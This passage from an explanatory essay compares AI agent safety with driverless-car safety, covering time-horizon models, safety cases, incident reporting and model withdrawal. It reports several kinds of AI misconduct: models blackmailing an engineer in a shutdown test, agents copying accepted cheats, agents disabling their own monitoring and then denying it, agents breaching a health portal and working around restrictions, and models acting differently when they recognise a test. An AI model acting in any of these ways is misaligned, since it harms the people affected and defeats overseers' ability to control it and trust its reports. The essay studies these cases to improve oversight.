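The first training set showed the right behaviour in situations very like the test, but training on it removed only a third of the misbehaviour. Examples that explained the choice removed much more. However, training on test-like cases did not improve results on separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than the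 later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues call such fixes risky because they remove the warning sign and leave most of the problem.

Training on the advice data matched the best result on the tests with a twenty-eighth of the data, even though the model only gives advice to a person facing a dilemma in that data, while in the tests it acts through software tools. It also gave the best overall score on the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of Claude's values, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about those values and stories of AIs behaving well cut blackmail from 65% to 19%.

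The original fault looks like a gap in the training data, because almost all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, and the misbehaviour appeared when the models had tools. Adding tool descriptions to the chats, even though no chat required a tool, made the models improve faster on the tests. As with ALVINN's structured noise, varying something irrelevant made the learned behaviour depend less on the training setting.

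These results come from one company's tests of its own smaller models, and the researchers do not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat where its rewards encourage cheating. Still, the experiment suggests why a fix can fail in one case and carry over in another. The examples that carried over included the reason an action was right, which examples of the action alone leave open.

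### The failure rate per minute

A long task gives an agent many chances to go wrong. METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's 50% time horizon. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple model of the results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

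S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate p is

T_p = T₅₀ × ln p / ln 0.5,

which for 80% is 0.32 of T₅₀.

The formula also describes a driver who never recovers from a first mistake, which is the pessimistic assumption behind the quadratic bound for drivers trained by imitation. Ord took the formula's good fit as a hint that agents recover poorly from mistakes. People seemed to do better. They completed about half the tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed 0.4% of twelve-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%.

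In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another researcher's analysis showed that the failure rate falls as tasks get longer. The revised model is

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where λ sets the scale and k the change in the failure rate. A k of 1 gives the constant rate, and a smaller k means the rate falls. Agents have a k of about 0.6 and people about 0.37. The horizon for success rate p becomes T₅₀ × (ln p / ln 0.5)^(1/k), which makes high reliability much harder to reach. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours, from which the two models imply these horizons.

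| Success rate | Constant failure rate | Falling rate, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes | 1.4 minutes |

METR's measurements at 80% have sometimes been lower than either prediction. Its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was 14.5 hours at 50% and just over one hour at 80%. The constant rate predicts 4.7 hours at 80%, and the falling rate predicts 2.2. Measurement error may explain part of the gap. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), errors in the human times probably push 80% horizons down and the best models' 50% horizons up. By March, the 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 (Cotra, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

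The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI, while beyond that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Ordinary work may be harder still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates on METR's scale with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and calculated that at 80% success the estimates were 33 and 41 times too long. Uncertainty about human times would not explain a gap that large, since ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that it could move horizons by a factor of about 2.3.

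Andrej Karpathy, who led the computer vision team for Tesla's Autopilot, argued in a 2025 interview that for agents, as for self-driving cars, each additional nine of reliability (from 90% to 99%, then to 99.9%) takes about as much work as the one before. Requiring one more nine divides the horizon by 10 under the constant failure rate, and by about 46 when k is 0.6. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the recent pace that Kinniment and colleagues report, regaining the lost length takes about a year in the first case and 20 months in the second.

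### Whether agents drift

Ord's revised estimate is that agents' failure rate falls during a task, whereas it would rise if they drifted as driving systems trained by imitation do. This is only weak evidence against drift, because a mix of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern. Most early failures would be on hard tasks, so the longest runs would mostly be on easy ones.

METR's repeated runs suggest that much of the failure of OpenAI's GPT-5 comes from tasks it cannot do at all, which is an ordinary shortfall in capability. METR normally runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the model's 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run were a separate coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

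*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested for drift more directly. The researchers gave models a simple task, keeping a running total of numbers looked up in a list, and planted errors in the record of earlier steps. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the models made. Larger models were no less prone to this, but models trained to reason before answering largely avoided it. Developers train such models partly by reinforcement learning on their own attempts, which may give them practice at recovering from errors, much as DAgger does for a driving policy.

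Agents can also repeat their own past choices, a problem related to the causal confusion that kept stopped cars stationary. Vaid showed agents an accepted cheat as their own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 repeated it. In another experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. Clearing an agent's history is an easy remedy, but it has no close equivalent in a moving car.

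### People who check an agent's work

People who review an agent's work miss some of its errors, as people supervising a car do, and the agent's training can make them miss more. A driver may relax because a car drives well, but the car has not been trained to look safe to its driver. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models to earn people's approval, then gave people a few minutes to check the answers. The training made the answers more convincing but not more accurate. The rate at which reviewers accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems.

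People also supervise differently as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns against 5%, which suggests that the difference is not simply automation complacency. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for problems. The figures do not measure how many errors either group missed.

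Code reviewers usually have more time than Uber's operator in Tempe, who had a few seconds. They can wait, run the program and ask a second person. METR, for instance, has several people check each run that looks like reward hacking, and its full evaluations take at least a week or two. The difficulty is the amount of work to review, because METR finds that agents typically work several times faster than people. If four agents each finish a day's work every two hours, their reviewer has 30 minutes for each result. Reviewers then need software to choose what they read, so they don't see the errors that the software misses.

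### Does broad knowledge help?

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor who has advised NHTSA on safety, compared language models with self-driving cars in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023). In her account, a language model guesses the next words from the text it was trained on, and a driving network makes similar guesses from labelled images. Neither can exercise judgement in a situation its training did not cover, so their failures are hard to predict. She also argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer rather than removing it.

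The best argument against extending this to current models is that they are trained on text about almost everything. A driving network trained on a few cities has no concept of a closed road beyond the closures in its data, whereas a language model can describe hundreds of kinds of closure and explain why each matters. Developers can also give a language model a rule in words. Kutasov and colleagues improved a model's actions with essays, stories and advice, but ALVINN could not have learned about bridges from such texts. Claude Opus 5.5 recognised the faulty test every time and said so, which is close to the judgement that Cummings found missing.

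Yet the other models in Vaid's experiments had received the same rule in the same words, and most of them still cheated once a teammate's cheat had passed.

Robots are a closer comparison with cars because many now run on models first trained broadly on images and text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right. When they swapped the views, the arm never completed the assigned task and usually did one it had learned from that camera angle instead. Training the model to predict how a task would unfold regardless of viewpoint raised the success rate from zero to 58%.

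*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata et al., 2026) reports a similar test on several robot models. The one built on the vision-language model with the best general scores relied heavily on the camera angle, while a much smaller model did not rely on it at all. Broad knowledge seems to help when later training draws on it, but a narrow set of demonstrations can still train a model not to use it.

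### Where the comparison breaks down

Language models can learn to recognise when they are being tested without being programmed to do so. Driving networks do not recognise tests, and Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests only because engineers had written code for it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

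A model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When Anthropic's researchers ran the blackmail scenario in 2025, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it stated that the situation was a test. The statements may not have caused the difference, but a good test result is weaker evidence if the model might act differently in real use. Kutasov and colleagues therefore experimented on models that had finished their initial training before Anthropic published the scenario.

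Hostile users also undermine the statistics. A fleet's crash rate is an average over the situations its cars happen to meet, and few people on the road try to make a car crash, whereas people do try to make language models misbehave. If one request in ten million produces dangerous instructions, ordinary users will rarely make that request, but an attacker can search for it and share it. Counting failures in normal use, the method behind Waymo's injury figures, cannot measure this risk.

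General-purpose models can also cause harm through a longer series of steps. The planners described earlier choose a path for the next few seconds, and their worst errors are usually over quickly. In the blackmail scenario, the model reads a company's emails, identifies who is about to shut it down, finds evidence of an affair and writes a threat. It carries out each step competently, so a check for unusual or clumsy behaviour might find nothing wrong before the threat.

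General-purpose models also lack an operational design domain that can be narrowed when something goes wrong. California could take Waymo's cars off freeways because everybody agrees on what a freeway is. A general-purpose model might draft a contract, repair a database and answer a medical question within an hour, and METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Evidence that a model is safe in one use is therefore weak evidence that it is safe in another. A developer can withhold particular tools or refuse certain requests, but has to define each limit without agreed categories of use.

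Copies of a language model share their faults, as the cars in a fleet do, but they can also learn from one another while they work. Vaid placed 256 agents in a network where each could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one that always cheated. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Over four rounds the overall share rose from 11% to 30%, but it reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so cheating does not always spread, even without warnings. Vaid recommends that systems run hidden tests on work before other agents can copy it, and label it as accepted only if it passes.

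## Which safety practices have carried over to general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have borrowed most of the practices that exposed faults in driverless cars, but none in full. They write safety arguments, report some incidents and have begun to allow outside reviews. They have no agreed failure rate, and no American regulator can order the recall of a model as NHTSA can for a car.

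### Safety cases

Safety cases have carried over in part. The first detailed proposal for advanced AI came from Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*. Under their method, a developer describes the system and its setting, then lists outcomes that must not happen, such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. The developer also has to justify its assumptions about the setting, for example that customers who can retrain the model will follow the terms of service. It then assesses the parts of the system and the whole. Four kinds of argument can support the conclusion:

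- Inability: the model could not cause the outcome even if it tried.
- Control: monitoring and other safeguards would stop it.
- Trustworthiness: it could cause the outcome but would not.
- Deference: a trusted AI adviser judges it safe.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches, only as an illustration, a safety case based on a model's lack of dangerous capabilities. The case uses capability tests to argue that the chance of the model causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more is below one in ten million per year. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then wrote more detailed templates. One is for arguing that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks, based on its low scores on tasks chosen to represent each kind of attack. Another relies on safeguards to control the model. To test them, a red team makes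 the model misbehave as cleverly as it can and measures how often the safeguards catch it.

Google DeepMind (2025) made safety cases part of its release policy. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, a company governance body must approve a safety case before general release. The company has also published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the risk of scheming, the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. It claims that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation, and uses test results to argue that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

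*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of that argument by six outsiders, who spent about four person-months on it. They found counterexamples to the claim about stealth, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024 without anyone involved hiding anything. The tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked stealth on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked stealth in real use. The reviewers also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They judged the case by the standard for a release decision, which may have been harsh because it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used the case to make such a decision.

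Anthropic publishes risk reports instead. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote a pilot report, which the company released with one internal and one outside review. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now requires a risk report every three to six months. Each report must cover the company's evidence on dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, the remaining risk and whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and one other officer decide whether the assessment is adequate.

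### Tests at release or hazards managed throughout

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects that AI safety cases leave out most of the method that the term "safety case" refers to. It argues that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its hazards at every stage of design, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. AI developers mostly start their safety cases after training has finished. They argue that the model is safe to release because they looked for dangerous behaviour and found too little to rule out release.

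The alternative from Feakins and colleagues begins with a list of hazards and records what the developer did about each one, from the first design decision until the model is retired. For knowledge of biological weapons, the record might start with the training text, which is too large to clean completely. It would continue with training the model to refuse dangerous requests, then with further safeguards because that training is imperfect. A named person would then accept the remaining risk or order more work. Feakins and colleagues also found a faulty step in one of the templates for cyberattacks, which attaches evidence directly to the claim that the model poses no risk of novel attacks without arguing why the evidence is enough.

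The Claude 4 models' safety training lacked tool use. Testing before release could reveal the resulting blackmail. Developers reviewing hazards before training might have asked whether good behaviour in chats would carry over to work with tools, while the training data was still easy to change.

One reply is that the proposals are less narrow than critics claim. Clymer and colleagues say that developers could adapt their framework to training decisions, and Buhl and colleagues note that some industries begin a safety case before development. Feakins and colleagues answer that these remarks have little effect on the actual templates.

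Classical safety engineering starts from a specification, but Lee and colleagues point out that developers discover many of a general-purpose model's capabilities only after training it. Developers may therefore be unable to trace a hazard to the design decision that produced it. This limits what hazard analysis can achieve, but it is not a reason to skip it. Waymo still analyses how its networks might cause harm, even though they are opaque too. However, Feakins and colleagues illustrate their method with an outline assembled from published research. Nobody will know how many hazards the method finds that release tests miss until somebody applies it to a model in development.

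*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a survey of expert views, reports different doubts from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He expects that arguing a model is safe will distort researchers' judgement, much as Leveson warned in older industries. He also thinks companies are unlikely to produce convincing cases for extremely capable models if those models arrive within about four years. A convincing case would need security that could withstand the best state hackers and good evidence that the model is not scheming. Greenblatt does not expect a company that lacks these to stop on its own, so he would rather have researchers collect evidence of danger.

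Clymer defends the exercise because it made him consider failures that are too rare to appear in tests but common enough to occur among millions of uses. He still favours risk reports for now, because they take less work and are easier to get political support for. Feakins and colleagues regard the harm to researchers' judgement as a symptom of paper safety.

A company's risk report can still contain errors that favour the company. In an external review, METR (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February risk report which argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests. It found that the report relied on a staff survey too small and too loosely worded to show much, and that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no", a minor mistake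 that favoured the company's conclusion.

### The missing operating domain

A car can check most of the conditions in its operational design domain itself, using a map of the permitted roads, a clock and rain sensors. A general-purpose model has no such list of conditions, because its developer leaves customers to find uses for it. Buhl and colleagues expect a typical AI safety case to cover open-ended use by many people. The condition that matters most is often the user's purpose, which the model cannot observe, since a student and an attacker may ask about a virus in the same words.

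Developers therefore limit parts of the model's use:

- Usage rules forbid certain purposes, and software filters block some of the requests that break the rules.
- Limits on tools decide whether an agent can reach the internet, spend money or change files.
- Staged access gives a new model to a few known customers first.

Usage rules alone resemble the Autopilot manual, which warned drivers against unsuitable roads while the software let them keep using it there. Filters are closer to a geofence that stops the car at the boundary, provided they are running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that the filters it introduced in May 2025 to block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations until April 2026.

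Limiting a model's tools is the nearest equivalent of taking Waymo's cars off freeways, since a developer can define the limits exactly and impose them in a day. Anthropic did this in October 2026, when it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The drawback is also similar, because an agent is much less useful without the internet.

Releasing a model in stages resembles opening a driverless service one district at a time. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners, at the US government's request. This kind of release gives weaker evidence about use by the general public than a new district gives about similar streets, because trusted partners are unlikely to include anyone trying to misuse the model.

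Laboratories also base safeguards on what a model can do, regardless of where it is used. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company strengthened its protections before release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has similar capability levels, including one for stealth and situational awareness. These levels indicate how much harm a model could do, but not where it works reliably, which a carmaker has to establish before specifying the roads its system can drive on.

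This causes trouble for companies that build a model into their own products. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical manufacturer that wants an AI agent to write the code for robots working beside people. The manufacturer needs a safety case for the robot, and part of it depends on the agent. A supplier of brake electronics can provide a safety case for its component that states what it assumes about the car, and the carmaker then checks those assumptions. Developers of leading AI models provide no such safety case. They may also update a model without the manufacturer's agreement, so the robot's safety case might no longer describe the software in use.

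### Why there is no figure per mile

General-purpose models have no agreed counterpart to crashes per mile. The first difficulty is choosing the denominator, because rates per conversation, per task and per hour of work can move in opposite directions. Suppose an agent takes 10 unauthorised actions in a million six-minute sessions, and its successor takes 20 in a million one-hour sessions. The rate per session has doubled, but the rate per hour has fallen to a fifth of what it was. Miles of driving vary too, but researchers can compare miles on the same streets, as Waymo and IIHS did.

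The numerator, the count of incidents, is no easier to measure. A crash leaves damage, and an insurer or the police may record it independently. An agent that enters the wrong database may leave only a line in a log, so the count depends on how hard the developer looks. A company that improves its monitoring will appear to have a worse model. There is also no human baseline, because nobody records how many times employees exceed their permissions per million tasks.

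OpenAI has published something close to a failure rate for conversations about suicide. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. In a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI judged that a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. Multiplying 0.15% by the 9% that failed would not give an overall failure rate, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. The figures are still more useful than a list of incidents, because they show how often such conversations occur and whether the model has improved.

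Counting past events cannot show that the risk of a catastrophe is low enough. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below Buhl and colleagues' objective of one in ten million per year would take about 30 million years without a catastrophe. A safety case for that objective has to rest on reasons why a catastrophe would not happen, so weaknesses in those reasons, such as the claim about stealth, matter much more than they would for a fleet with a long crash record.

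### Incident reports

Legislators have copied incident reporting more directly. The three main AI laws compare with the American crash-reporting order as follows.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Certain crashes with automation in use shortly before impact | Five days for serious crashes | NHTSA |
| California's SB 53 | Injury or death from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer to evade controls and so materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for imminent danger |
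| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same events | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

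GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that all three AI laws drew on companies' own safety frameworks. The companies have in turn added legal duties to their procedures. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents.

The crash order has a simpler trigger. A company can establish within hours that its car hit something, and it must report the crash whoever was at fault. Under SB 53, the developer must judge whether its model's deception "materially" increased catastrophic risk, unless a person has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has caused harm. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, so the rule leaves out most of what an engineer would want to learn from.

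The agent incidents of 2026 fell largely into this gap. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most from May or June.

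Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, one of its smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder through a website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026, and other press reports).

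Neither the breach nor the tip appears to have injured anyone, so SB 53 probably did not require a report of either. The EU's wider definition might cover a similar breach of a European health portal. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) describes a harder case. Two agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so. This behaviour resembles the deception described in SB 53. OpenAI said it might be harmless over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. Under SB 53, OpenAI makes the first judgement about whether the risk had materially increased.

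When a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, the company told NHTSA the same day. Detection explains part of the contrast, because a collision is easier to notice than a form submitted to a website. California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. But detection does not explain every delay, and none of the three AI laws clearly requires a developer whose agent has entered a computer system to warn the system's owner. Reporting the Medicare portal incident to a California office, for example, would not have informed anyone in Australia.

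Secrecy also limits what others can learn. NHTSA publishes its crash reports, so IIHS could check Waymo's record. California exempts incident reports under SB 53 from its public records law and will publish only an anonymised summary once a year. Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed report might teach an attacker how to repeat the incident, though that reason did not apply to reports of how a car entered a construction zone.

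### Outside review

Outside review has begun, mostly on terms the companies set. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement sets deadlines for a voluntary accord the companies signed in September. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

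Anthropic's policy requires an outside firm to check about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its judgements about risk were right. A full outside review of a risk report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that could largely automate AI research and the public version omits important information. A trust that helps to govern the company can also request one. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their disagreements. These are strong terms, but the reviewers get 30 days, while the review of Google DeepMind's much narrower case took six people three months of part-time work.

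METR has also assessed several companies together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from agents working inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. This is closer to a safety inspection than a review of one document is, and it covers models that the public has never used. It was a pilot, and the companies volunteered. Independent oversight of driverless cars is not far ahead, since Waymo also chooses its own auditors.

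### Pausing and withdrawing a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it faster than Waymo can update its fleet. On 28 April 2025, OpenAI began to remove a GPT-4o update that it had released three days earlier, because the update made the model flatter users and endorse doubtful decisions. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a specification failure. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the results of the usual tests looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured flattery.

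Companies also held models back in 2026. In August Anthropic said it had no plan to release a model it called Model 2, which was apparently stronger than its best existing one. It also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports both announcements. That month OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

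All of these were the companies' own decisions, and competition makes them harder to promise in advance. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The company dropped that promise in the February 2026 version, arguing that if one careful developer stops, less careful ones set the pace. A carmaker could not use its rivals' worse cars to justify keeping a defective one on the road. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations: when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but cannot make a strong argument for safety, or when all its close competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards fall short of theirs.

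Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. This power is of little use once a model's weights are public. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. Deleting a copy from a website only stops new downloads from that site. A carmaker can write to registered owners, but the developer of a published model does not know who has the other copies and cannot update them. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it to remove its refusals. Tests before release therefore have to catch the faults that a carmaker could fix later through a recall, and they have to include tests of how the model behaves after somebody has tried to remove its safeguards.

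| Practice | Status in driving | Status in general-purpose models | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | In use at leading companies; compulsory under new UN rules where countries apply them | In part: templates, one detailed published case and regular risk reports | Developers discover capabilities after training |
| Stated operating domain | Adopted, and regulators can narrow it | Mostly absent; filters, tool limits and staged access replace some of it | Uses are open-ended and the user's purpose is hidden |
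| Failure rate | Published for Waymo, rarely for others | Absent, apart from figures on single subjects | No agreed unit of use, independent count or human baseline |
| Incident reports | Compulsory for certain crashes, and mostly public | In part: compulsory for the gravest events, and mostly confidential | Incidents are hard to detect and the legal triggers need judgement |
| Outside review | In part: official approval in some countries, chosen auditors elsewhere | In part: voluntary reviews, with auditors promised by the end of 2026 | No agreed standard, little time and access on the companies' terms |
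| Recall or withdrawal | Adopted, with legal force | In part: quick for hosted models, impossible for published weights | Competition, and copies outside the developer's control |
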